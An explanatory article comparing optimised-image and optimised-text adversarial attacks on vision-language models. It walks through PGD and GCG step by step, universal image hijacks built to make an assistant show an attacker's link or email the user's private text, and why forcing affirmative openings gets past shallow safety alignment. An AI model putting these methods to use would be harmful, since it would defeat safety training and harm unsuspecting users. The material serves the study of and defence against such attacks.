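# Image attacks and text attacks on multimodal AI models: which is stronger

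## What is attacked, by whom, and what counts as success

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers train these models to follow users' instructions and refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for inputs that make the training fail. An attacker can alter the pixels of a picture or the words of a prompt. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about which attack is stronger.

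The disagreement developed around a 2023 experiment on LLaVA, an open VLM, in which optimised images mostly beat optimised text. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) concluded that images "currently present a stronger attack vector", though they said text attacks might get much better.

Whether image or text attacks are stronger depends on the attacker's access, the model's design and the attacker's goal. An attacker with a copy of the model can alter an image in ways that someone typing into a website cannot. Some models take in an image as continuous numbers, while others convert it into tokens first, which makes the attack harder. Getting forbidden instructions out of one's own chatbot also has different requirements from taking over someone else's.

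### How a picture reaches the language model

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a model that can take a photograph of a dog on grass and the question "What animal is this?" as input. LLaVA is an adapter model, which means it joins a separately trained image encoder to a language model through a learned connector.

The model processes the question like any other text. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up each one's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token.

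The photograph has further to go. The software crops it to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) sets out. An encoder called CLIP turns the patches into 576 vectors. These are in CLIP's own format, which the language model cannot use, so the connector converts them. In the original LLaVA the connector was a single matrix W:

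H = W · Z

where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H holds vectors of the same length as word embeddings. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, swapped the matrix for a small two-layer network and raised the input resolution to 336 by 336 pixels. The model then places the converted vectors in front of the embedded question, and the language model works through the whole row and predicts an answer one token at a time.

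The converted image vectors are often called soft tokens. Unlike a word's embedding, which must be an entry in the vocabulary table, a soft token can take any value the encoder and connector can produce, and it changes slightly whenever a pixel's value changes slightly.

The recipe still works at a much larger scale. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a connector of 50 million parameters between an encoder of about 400 million and a language model of 743 billion, leaving both unchanged. On entering the language model, the average soft token pointed in a direction almost unrelated to that of the average word (a cosine similarity of 0.02, where 1 means the same direction). By layer 77 the similarity was 0.91. Yet a simple classifier on the connector's output could already separate object from background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5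 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In that model, at least, most of the picture's meaning is present before the language model processes it, so an attacker who can steer the encoder's output can change a great deal of that meaning.

Lee and colleagues note that most current VLMs are made by training the encoder and language model together, so freezing both is no longer the usual practice.

A fusion model handles the dog differently. Its developers train it from the start on images and text that are both in the form of discrete tokens. In Chameleon, a family of fusion models, an encoder turns the photograph into 1,024 vectors and a further step converts each one into a token, as Rando, Korevaar and colleagues describe in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024). The conversion is a kind of rounding. The tokenizer has a codebook, a fixed list of K reference vectors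 e₁ to e_K, and it replaces each image vector hᵢ with the number of the nearest entry. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, write this as

qᵢ = argminₖ ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖₂

The language model receives the numbers q₁ to q₁₀₂₄ and treats them like the numbers that represent words. Because of the rounding, the output doesn't change smoothly as an attacker changes the pixels. A slight change to a vector has no effect until the vector crosses the border between two codebook entries, and then the token changes.

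Labels such as "early fusion" and "natively multimodal" don't reliably show which design a model has. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) uses "early fusion" only for a single transformer that processes tokens of every kind, and classes the encoder-plus-connector design as late fusion. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classes LLaVA, which has an encoder and a connector, as early fusion. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes its models as "natively multimodal", but four of the five have a frozen vision encoder. The fifth, with 12 billion parameters, has no encoder. It multiplies raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels by a matrix, so it is neither an adapter model nor a fusion model.

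It is more useful to ask whether a system converts the image into discrete tokens before the language model receives it. Gemma 4 keeps the image input continuous, while LongCat-Next turns images, speech and text into discrete tokens. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes most multimodal systems as language models with other modalities added, so continuous image input is probably still more common.

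### Who attacks, and who has to hide

A language model trained only on internet text will continue almost any text, pleasant or not. Developers then align it. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two standard techniques. Instruction tuning trains the model further on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes it towards outputs that human raters prefer. The resulting aligned model is meant to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The Gemma Team's list of what its models should not produce is fairly typical: child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment.

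Neither technique specifically accounts for adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has optimised against the model. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers showed over a decade ago that minimal changes to a picture could make a classifier give it any label they chose. Carlini and colleagues applied the idea to aligned models, with the goal of producing harmful text instead of a wrong label. Their inputs usually mean nothing to a human reader, unlike the familiar prompts that talk a chatbot into playing a villain.

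Who supplies the input makes a large difference. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and wants an aligned model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In a hijack, the user is innocent. A third party plants an input where the user's assistant will pick it up, for example a picture on a web page, and the input takes control of what the model outputs. Bailey and colleagues built images meant to make an assistant recommend the attacker's link, email the user's private text to a stranger, or insist that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. (They also count jailbreak images as "image hijacks", which blurs the line somewhat.)

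The same confusion appears in writing on text attacks. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection", the usual name for planting instructions in a model's input, to mean jailbreaking. The US standards institute NIST has since published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). The OECD's summary of it lists direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and misuse violations.

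Stealth matters in a hijack because the attacker may need to trick someone into sending a picture to their assistant, so the picture has to look ordinary. Researchers enforce this with a pixel budget, ε, the largest change they allow to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one change by at most eight. An attacker may also control only part of what the model receives, such as one image on a page that the assistant views as a screenshot. Bailey and colleagues imitated that case by confining their changes to a square patch.

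A jailbreaker doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone, except perhaps an automatic filter, so the image can look like random noise. Rando and colleagues, who studied jailbreaks, therefore set no limit on how much their images could differ from the original.

Success rates do not measure how easily a user would notice an attack. Optimised text tends to be gibberish, which a user might notice, while an image altered within a small pixel budget still looks like an ordinary photo. This gives images an advantage in a hijack but almost none in a jailbreak. Even in a hijack the advantage is limited, because a third party can hide text where users don't look, such as at the bottom of a long email thread.

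### What the attacker has, and how far the attack reaches

With full access, or white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. With prompt-only access, or black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Anyone outside the company who attacks a closed commercial model has only this access. An attacker can also have partial access, because a product may combine a private language model with an image encoder that anyone can download.

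In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) surveyed 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities. Of these, 36 had black-box access, 16 had white-box access, four were in between, and nine mixed several levels. Images or video were involved in 58 of the 65, partly because the survey left out attacks on text-only models. Even so, the multimodal literature covers images far more than text.

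Bailey and colleagues assumed in their main experiments that the attacker has full access to the model. Their conclusion is therefore primarily about what an attacker can do with gradients. A company that keeps its weights private faces attackers who lack this access.

An attack is universal if one adversarial input works with many different user prompts. A hijacker practically needs this, because they cannot know what the user will ask. A jailbreaker can build a new image for every request, although a single reusable image is more convenient. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model that the attacker did not optimise it against. An attacker who can only prompt a closed model can therefore build the attack on an open model and then try it on the closed one.

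Papers use the words "universal" and "transfer" inconsistently. Rando and colleagues use "transfer attacks" when they optimise an image on one set of prompts and test it on others, while Bailey and colleagues call an image's ability to work on new prompts "context transferability". It is safer to keep "universal" for success on new prompts and "transfer" for success on new models, because an image can do very well at one and fail completely at the other.

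Attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the attack achieves its goal, but papers define that goal differently. Carlini and colleagues counted a success whenever the model's output contained a chosen toxic word. Bailey and colleagues required an exact match for the attack that forces a fixed sentence, because a garbled web address is useless to a phisher. For their jailbreaks, they used a looser standard, in which a human decided whether the model had made a reasonable effort to do what the prompt asked. Rando and colleagues used two other AI models to judge success, one to detect unsafe answers and one to detect refusals.

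An 80% success rate on one of these scales is not equivalent to 80% on another. Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable, provided that both attacks face the same test and the paper includes a no-attack baseline. The baseline is needed because aligned models occasionally comply without any attack, as Chameleon did on 2.5% of Rando and colleagues' prompts.

### Three things an image can do

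So far "image attack" has mostly meant an optimised perturbation, a pattern of pixel changes computed to push the model towards a chosen output. A person looking at the picture sees noise or nothing unusual.

An attacker can also write an instruction into an image for the model to read and follow. This is called a typographic attack, and it needs no gradients, so people with prompt-only access can use it. Its classification as an image attack is debatable, because the instruction is ordinary language placed in an image. It may work because safety training is commonly strongest for typed text, as Jain and colleagues argue.

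The remaining type of attack alters an image so that the model misidentifies its content, for example by taking a dog for a cat, and answers accordingly. Using discrete tokens doesn't prevent this. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked an image classifier built on a discrete tokenizer called UniTok. With a pixel budget of only 2/255, they reduced its average accuracy over three datasets from 84.1% to zero. They also made a full VLM give a false caption by altering a picture until its tokens matched those of a different picture. This required access to the tokenizer but not to the language model.

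Bailey and colleagues distinguish between changing the data in an image and hiding instructions in it. This matters because an attack that makes a model misdescribe a photograph may not be able to make it send an email. The distinction also narrows the 2023 claim, which rests on optimised perturbations and on the idea that adjusting pixel values in many small steps works better than swapping one token for another. Successful typographic attacks are therefore not evidence for that claim.

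The categories overlap, though. Bailey and colleagues also trained patches that had to work anywhere in the image, and recognisable objects and pieces of text appeared in them during optimisation.

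## How an image and a text are optimised towards the same output

An attacker with full access to a VLM can choose a target response, then keep changing either an image or a text until the model produces it. Both attacks can use the same target and the same measure of progress. They differ in how the attacker finds each change and in how much computation each change takes.

### The loss that both attacks lower

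A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The attacker picks a target response and looks for an input that makes its tokens as probable as possible. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents devised new text attacks, uses the name "token-forcing loss" for the quantity that the attacker minimises:

L(x) = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is everything the model receives, including the attacker's image or text, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. The formula is the cross-entropy of the target, which is zero if the model is certain to produce the target and grows as the target becomes less likely.

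Suppose the target is "Sure, here is", counted as three tokens. The model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02. Given "Sure", it gives "here" 0.6, and given both, it gives "is" 0.9. The probability of the whole target is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.011, and the loss is 4.53. Most of that loss comes from the low probability of "Sure". If the attacker changes the input so that "Sure" has a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole target rises to 0.27 and the loss falls to 1.31.

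In that example, the model received the word "Sure" before it predicted "here", although it would almost never have produced "Sure" itself. In this technique, called teacher forcing, the software feeds the model the earlier target tokens regardless of what the model would have written, so a single run through the network gives the probabilities of all the target tokens. Without teacher forcing, as Carlini and colleagues explain, the attacker would have to let the model generate a response one token at a time, check whether the result was harmful, and then trace the gradient back through as many runs as there were tokens.

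The target output depends on the attacker's goal. A hijacker who wants the assistant to show a particular link can use the whole sentence containing that link. A jailbreaker has a harder choice, because a harmful request has many possible answers and the attacker may not know any of them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task, and leaves the model to write the rest of the answer.

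The target repeats the user's request because, if it were only "Sure", the optimiser might find text that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke". The model would then be very likely to begin with "Sure", but would go on to tell a joke. Zou and colleagues note that earlier image attacks often worked with only the first token as the target, but that an image gives the attacker more to optimise. Image and text attacks can therefore use the same loss function but work best with different targets.

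An attack can optimise an input towards text that doesn't answer any particular request. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) collected 66 derogatory sentences and optimised an image to make the model more likely to produce them, with no user prompt present. They then placed the finished image before harmful requests. The idea came from prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by optimising its input instead of its weights. For comparison, they optimised text with the same loss on the same sentences. They used 32 text tokens because an image takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4, one of the models they attacked.

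### Why a few opening words are often enough

A model that would otherwise refuse a request will carry it out once it has said "Sure". The most developed explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's responses. They call this shallow safety alignment.

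Aligned models start their refusals in very similar ways. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. A model that has learned ordinary English tends to continue such an opening with a refusal, so training can make a model look safe by teaching it little more than the opening.

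They also tested the reverse by feeding aligned models the first few tokens of a harmful answer and letting the models continue. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Across harmful answers, the aligned models' predictions differed greatly from the base models' at the first few tokens and much less at later ones.

The proposed explanation is that training rarely covers the middle of a harmful answer. People who write example responses for training do not write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it generates itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever generates a harmful opening for the training to correct.

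Attacks on the opening words exploit this, and *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) cites Zou and colleagues' method as an example. The explanation applies equally to images and text because it concerns what the model does after the opening, whatever caused it.

These experiments are from 2024 and used Llama 2 and the first Gemma models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as a known property of current models, but cites the 2024 work for it. To counter shallow alignment, Qi and Panda's group trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to several attacks. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at those tokens differs between harmful and harmless answers,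 and the difference gets clearer as the answer gets longer. Forcing the opening of an answer should be much less effective against a model with a defence like this.

Even on an undefended model, an attack can reach a low loss without achieving what the attacker wants. In one of Carlini and colleagues' text attacks, the model Vicuna produced the abusive phrase in the target, then said it was kidding and offered to help. Bailey and colleagues found that images they had optimised for a long time matched the target perfectly but were useless as jailbreaks, because the model agreed to the request, repeated it, and stopped.

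### How an image changes in one step

The standard way to optimise an image is projected gradient descent (PGD). The software runs the picture and the prompt through the encoder, the connector and the language model, and computes the loss. This is a forward pass. A backward pass then works through the same network in reverse and produces the gradient, which contains one number for each pixel value. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. (In a fusion model, the rounding in the image tokenizer blocks the gradient, so the attacker needs a workaround.)

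Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update rule. They were trying to make image classifiers fail, so they moved the pixels in the direction that raised the loss on the correct label. An attacker who wants to force a target has to lower the loss instead, which turns their plus sign into a minus:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

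The sign function reduces each component of the gradient ∇L to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, the step size α, in whichever direction should lower the loss. The projection Π then brings back any value that falls outside the pixel budget or the valid range for an image.

Discarding the size of the gradient makes sense when the budget limits each pixel separately. Changing a pixel with a weak gradient doesn't reduce how far the attacker can change one with a strong gradient, so the attacker may as well move both as far as the step allows.

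This example shows the fourth step of an image attack on three invented pixel values. The current values differ from the originals because of the first three steps. The pixel budget is 8/255 and the step size is 2.4/255.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 251 |
| Allowed range | 112 to 128 | 56 to 72 | 243 to 255 |
| Current value | 127.2 | 61.6 | 253.4 |
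| Gradient of the loss | −0.8 | +0.03 | −0.002 |
| After the step | 129.6 | 59.2 | 255.8 |
| After projection | 128 | 59.2 | 255 |
| After rounding | 128 | 59 | 255 |

Pixel A has a negative gradient, so raising its value should lower the loss, and the step raises it by 2.4. This takes it past its limit of 128, so the projection brings it back to 128. Pixel B has a positive gradient, so its value goes down. Pixel C moves as far as pixel A, although its gradient is 400 times weaker. Its budget would allow a value of 259, but pixel values cannot exceed 255, so it stops there.

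The attacker repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The values stay fractional until the last row, where Bailey and colleagues round each one to a whole number from 0 to 255 so that the result is an ordinary image. Rounding shifts a value by at most half a unit, which is small compared with a budget of eight but could undo much of the attack when the budget is one.

Researchers use the name PGD for somewhat different procedures. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise, set a budget so large that it hardly mattered, and ran up to 500 steps with a step size of 0.2. In the 2023 attack on MiniGPT-4, Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 steps, each using eight of their target sentences. Bailey and colleagues describe their method as projected gradient descent but mention no sign function. They report training with stochastic gradient descent, which normally moves each pixel in proportion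 to its gradient, so pixel A would move much further than pixel C.

A method that only follows the gradient can get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at different images but with very similar losses. They concluded that an attacker who only uses gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. But they used small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the result is only suggestive for a VLM.

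### One image for many prompts

So far, the image has had to work with a single prompt. A hijack needs a universal image, and Bailey and colleagues' method for making one is Behaviour Matching. It optimises one image over a large set of prompts C:

x̂ = argminₓ Σ L(x, c, B(c)), summed over all prompts c in C

The function B describes the behaviour the attacker wants by mapping each user prompt to the response the hijacked model should give. The attacker takes a batch of prompts, pairs the current image with each one, and computes the loss against each prompt's target response. The attacker then adds the gradients and updates the image once. Changes that help with one prompt but harm the others tend to cancel out, so the image's effect gradually depends less on the exact question.

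To make the assistant show a fixed link, B returned the same sentence for every prompt. To make it leak private text, B returned a command to send an email with the user's prompt copied into the body. The second attack is harder to learn because one image has to produce a different output for each prompt. The prompts for both attacks came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, and the researchers kept other instructions back for testing.

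For jailbreaks, the ideal B would return what the model would have said before its safety training. An attacker may not have that earlier version, so Bailey and colleagues used affirmative openings instead. They took these openings from Zou and colleagues' published set of harmful requests, which pairs each request with a matching opening.

The same procedure can optimise a patch instead of the whole picture. If the attacker can't predict where the patch will appear on the user's screen, the software puts it in a new random position for each image in the batch.

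### An image that imitates a text prompt

Some behaviours are easy to describe but hard to write examples of. In Bailey and colleagues' example, the model has to answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Its answers about nearby restaurants, rivers and train journeys should change too, and writing thousands of them would take a lot of work. But a one-sentence instruction makes the model behave this way immediately.

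Their solution, Prompt Matching, uses the model to produce its own targets. For each user prompt c, they ran the model with an ordinary picture I and the instruction p placed before the prompt, and recorded its output:

Bₚ(c) = M(I, p + c)

The model's output was first recorded with a text instruction in the prompt. The instruction was then removed, and the image was optimised until the model's output was as close as possible to the recorded one. If this works, the image has the same effect as the instruction.

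The recorded output is a full set of probabilities for each token, not just the words that the model would write. These probabilities can reflect the instruction even when the prompt has nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower, which is true of most prompts. For example, when asked for the capital of the United States, the model answers "Washington" with or without the instruction. But it might give "Washington" a probability of 0.98 normally and 0.95 with the instruction, with the rest spread over other words. Optimising an image to reproduce the 0.95 and the spread therefore moves it slightly closer to having the instruction's effect, even though the question is irrelevant.

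The loss for each token position changes accordingly:

− Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

where v runs over the vocabulary, q(v) is the recorded probability and p(v) is the probability that the image produces. If q is 1 for a single token and 0 for the others, this reduces to the token-forcing loss. Otherwise it is lowest when p equals q, so the attacker is no longer trying to make the model certain of anything.

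Bailey and colleagues trained on the Alpaca instructions and on 30,000 requests, in ten different wordings, for the model to repeat its previous sentence. These requests presumably help because the answer changes a great deal when the sentence to repeat is a hidden instruction.

A more direct approach would be to optimise the image until its soft tokens matched the embeddings of the instruction. Bailey and colleagues tried this informally, as another group had before them, but neither could bring the soft tokens close enough to the embeddings to affect the model's behaviour much. Matching the output avoids this problem because the soft tokens need not resemble words, provided that the model responds as it would to the instruction.

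Prompt Matching is meant to give an image the same effect as a written instruction, and Bailey and colleagues regard the instruction's success rate as the upper limit for the image. The method is therefore useful only to an attacker who controls a picture but not the text around it.

### Why text has no small steps

In a text attack, the attacker usually adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, after the user's request and optimises only those tokens. The loss is the same as before, but the update is harder.

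The software can represent each position in the suffix as a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, where the current word's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives that word's embedding, and all the arithmetic after that is smooth. So text has a gradient too, with a number for every vocabulary word at every position, including words not currently at that position.

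The attacker can't take a small step along the gradient when changing text. A small step would turn the list of numbers that represents "apple" into a blend of about 0.9 "apple" and 0.1 "stone". The network could process this blend, but nobody can type it, and rounding it to the nearest real word gives "apple" again. A step large enough to reach "stone" goes far beyond the small changes for which the gradient is accurate.

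Some methods still use blends and convert them to words during or after optimisation. GBDA optimises a probability for each word at each position, and PEZ optimises embeddings and maps them back to real tokens. Zou and colleagues tested both on 100 strings that the attack had to make a model reproduce exactly, and neither method succeeded on any string with Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B-Chat. However, some newer methods of this kind match or beat the alternatives.

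The other approach is to treat the gradient as a rough guide to which words are worth trying. It goes back to Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who attacked classifiers that read text one character at a time. Changing a single letter in the word "mood" was enough to make one of them move a news story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". To find such changes, they estimated the effect of replacing a with b at position i as

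gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

where gᵢ(v) is the gradient for entry v at that position. One forward pass and one backward pass give the estimates for every possible replacement at once. Testing each replacement properly would take a separate forward pass for every character of the alphabet at every position.

*HotFlip* relies on the estimates, but *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) checks them. It picks one position, uses the gradient to shortlist k replacements, and then runs the model on each to measure the actual loss. Shin and colleagues wanted to find out what language models knew, not to attack them, so they searched for extra words that would draw the knowledge out. The best ending they found for judging whether a film review was positive was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", with which the model RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy. Optimised text has looked like this ever since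 because the loss doesn't reward making sense.

### One step of greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues' method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), makes what looks like a minor change to AutoPrompt. It considers replacements at every position in the suffix, where AutoPrompt commits to one position beforehand. A step goes like this:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient for every word at every position.
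2. At each position, shortlist the k words with the lowest gradients.
3. Make B candidates. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one randomly chosen position changed to a random word from that position's shortlist.
4. Run a forward pass on each candidate to get its actual loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again.

An invented vocabulary of four words is enough to show it: "apple", "river", "stone" and "cloud". The suffix has two positions and currently reads "apple river", with a loss of 4.0. The backward pass gives these gradients:

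| Word | Position 1 (now "apple") | Position 2 (now "river") |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| river | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| stone | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| cloud | −0.4 | −0.7 |

With k = 2, the shortlist is "stone" and "cloud" for position 1, and "cloud" and "apple" for position 2. That leaves four of the six possible swaps. The estimated change in loss from each swap is the new word's gradient minus the current word's. For "stone" in position 1, this is −0.9 − 0.2 = −1.1, so the loss should fall to 2.9.

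With B = 3, the random draw picks three of the four, and the model runs on each:

| Candidate | Loss estimated from the gradient | Loss from a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| stone river | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| apple cloud | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| cloud river | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| apple apple | 3.6 | not tested |

The candidate with the best estimate, "stone river", performs worse than the suffix the attacker already had. The best performer is "cloud river", which had the weakest estimate of the three. The attacker never tests "apple apple". The next step starts from "cloud river" and needs a new gradient, because changing one word alters the effect of the others.

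If the loss had been above 4.0 for all three candidates, the published algorithm would still have chosen the lowest. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, which may sometimes help the search leave a dead end.

In their main experiments, Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 640,000 possible single swaps at each step. The shortlists cut that to 5,120, and the attack tests roughly a tenth of those to change one token of the suffix.

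Letting the position vary made a large difference. With the same number of candidates per step, AutoPrompt made Vicuna-7B reproduce 25% of the target strings exactly, and GCG 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 3% and 57%. AutoPrompt probably does worse because it tests replacements at only one position per step, even if none of them would help much. Researchers have since published dozens more text optimisers, many of them variations on GCG.

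To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over several requests, much as Behaviour Matching does for images. Unlike Behaviour Matching, their method scales down large gradients before adding them, so that no single request can dominate the shortlist. It also starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, because this gave better results than optimising for all of them from the start.

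### What one step costs

Researchers often estimate that a forward pass takes 2N operations per token and a backward pass takes 4N, where N is the number of model parameters. *Claudini* uses this rule to give every attack the same compute budget. The rule can also be used to compare the compute needed for a step of PGD and a step of GCG.

Let c be the number of tokens that both attacks have in common, meaning the user's prompt, the text that the chat software puts around it, and the target. Let m be the number of image tokens and s the number of tokens in the suffix. A PGD step is one forward and one backward pass:

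image step ≈ 2N(c + m) + 4N(c + m) = 6N(c + m)

The image encoder adds its own forward and backward pass, but it is usually much smaller than the language model. A GCG step also starts with one forward and one backward pass, and then needs a forward pass for each of the B candidates:

text step ≈ 6N(c + s) + 2NB(c + s) = (2B + 6)N(c + s)

The earlier text methods fit into the same scheme if they run on a language model and make one change per step.

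| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Approximate cost of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (image) | 1 | 1 | 6N(c + m) |
| HotFlip (text) | 1 | 1 | 6N(c + s) |
| AutoPrompt (text) | 1 + k | 1 | (2k + 6)N(c + s) |
| GCG (text) | 1 + B | 1 | (2B + 6)N(c + s) |

An image and a suffix usually take up different numbers of tokens. LLaVA's image takes up 576, and a typical suffix 20. If both attacks also process 80 other tokens and the language model has 7 billion parameters, a PGD step takes about 28 trillion operations and a GCG step with 512 candidates about 720 trillion, or 26 times as many. The ratio would be about 172 if the image and the suffix took up the same number of tokens, but the image's extra tokens make each PGD pass longer.

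The gap in computation widens again if the text attack runs with a picture in the input, because the model then processes the image tokens with each of the 512 candidates. Storing the computation for everything before the suffix can avoid much of this extra work, since that part is the same for every candidate. A universal attack multiplies the computation for both the image and text attacks by the number of prompts in each step.

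The only direct measurement in these papers gives a smaller ratio. In the 2023 comparison on equal losses, Qi and colleagues ran their image attack and an AutoPrompt-style text attack for 5,000 steps each, and the text attack used about 12 times as much compute. Both attacks took up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4, so by the formula a factor of 12 corresponds to about 33 candidates per step, far fewer than the 512 that GCG tests.

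## Why a continuous input gives an attacker more control

In papers, the usual reason for expecting image attacks to be stronger is that pixels are continuous and text is not. This reason combines two separate explanations. The first is that an image carries much more information into the model than a short text does, so it may be able to force more outputs. The second is that gradients are a better guide to changing pixels than to swapping words.

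If text attacks are weaker because text allows too few possible inputs, longer text should make them as strong as image attacks. If they are weaker because effective text is hard to find, attackers need a better optimiser, and extra tokens may not help much.

### Counting the possible inputs

Qi and colleagues give the simplest argument that an attacker has more possible inputs to choose from with an image than with text. An image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, so there are 256^(3 × 224 × 224) possible images, or about 10^362507. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, there are only 10^128 texts of 32 tokens.

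An attacker can choose about 1.2 million bits in the image and 425 in the text. If each colour value can change by at most 16/255 in either direction, it still has up to 33 options, which leaves about 760,000 bits in the image.

But the number of possible inputs doesn't show which outputs they can produce. If an encoder turned every image into the same vector, an attacker could choose among 10^362507 images and still have no control over the model's output.

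Counting the possible inputs can only prove that some outputs are out of reach. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for text when prompts are much shorter than answers. There are then fewer possible prompts than answers, so for any model, some long answers have no short prompt that makes them likely. The huge number of possible images doesn't prove that every answer has an image that makes it likely.

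### Fort's scaling law

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how much output an attacker gets for each bit of input. Fort used text-only language models and changed the activations directly after the embedding layer, where an adapter model inserts its soft tokens.

In each run, the attacker could add any numbers to the vectors for the first *a* tokens in a random context. The target was a string of *t* random tokens, and the attack succeeded only if the model's most likely continuation matched all of them. Attacks with longer targets failed more often. Fort defined *t_max* as the target length at which half of the attacks succeeded.

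The law comes from counting bits on both sides. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂ V bits, so a target of t tokens takes t log₂ V bits. Each activation vector has d numbers stored at p bits each, so a vectors give the attacker adp bits. Suppose that fixing one bit of output takes χ bits of input, a quantity Fort calls the attack resistance. At the limit of the attacker's control,

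χ · t_max · log₂ V = a · d · p

which rearranges to

t_max = κa, with κ = dp / (χ log₂ V)

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that one token's activations can dictate. If the attacker can change only a fraction f of the numbers in each vector, the input bits shrink by that fraction. If one perturbation has to force n different targets in n different contexts, the output bits grow n times. The full law is therefore

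t_max = κfa / n

The smallest Pythia model that Fort tested has d = 512 and p = 16, with V at about 50,000. One vector holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, and one token holds log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. (The paper gives the number of possible vectors as 2^2048, but it should be 2^8192.) If each input bit fixed one output bit, a single vector could determine 525 tokens. Fort measured 24, which makes χ about 22.

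The abstract's range for χ, about 16 to 25, describes the Pythia family, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Other models vary more. Microsoft's Phi-1 had a χ of 49, three times that of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, although their vectors are the same length. κ also doesn't always grow with d. The largest Pythia had longer vectors than the 1.4-billion-parameter model but a lower κ, 105 compared with 128. The law seems to give the right order of magnitude, while much of the remaining variation seems to depend on how a model was trained.

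Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) later found similar numbers in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They placed one trainable vector before a text and optimised it until the model reproduced the text. On random words, the vector let Pythia-1.4B predict about 144 more tokens correctly, a χ of 14.5. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors are the same length, the gain was 295 tokens, a χ of about 6.5. Each bit of continuous input therefore controlled about twice as much output in the newer model.

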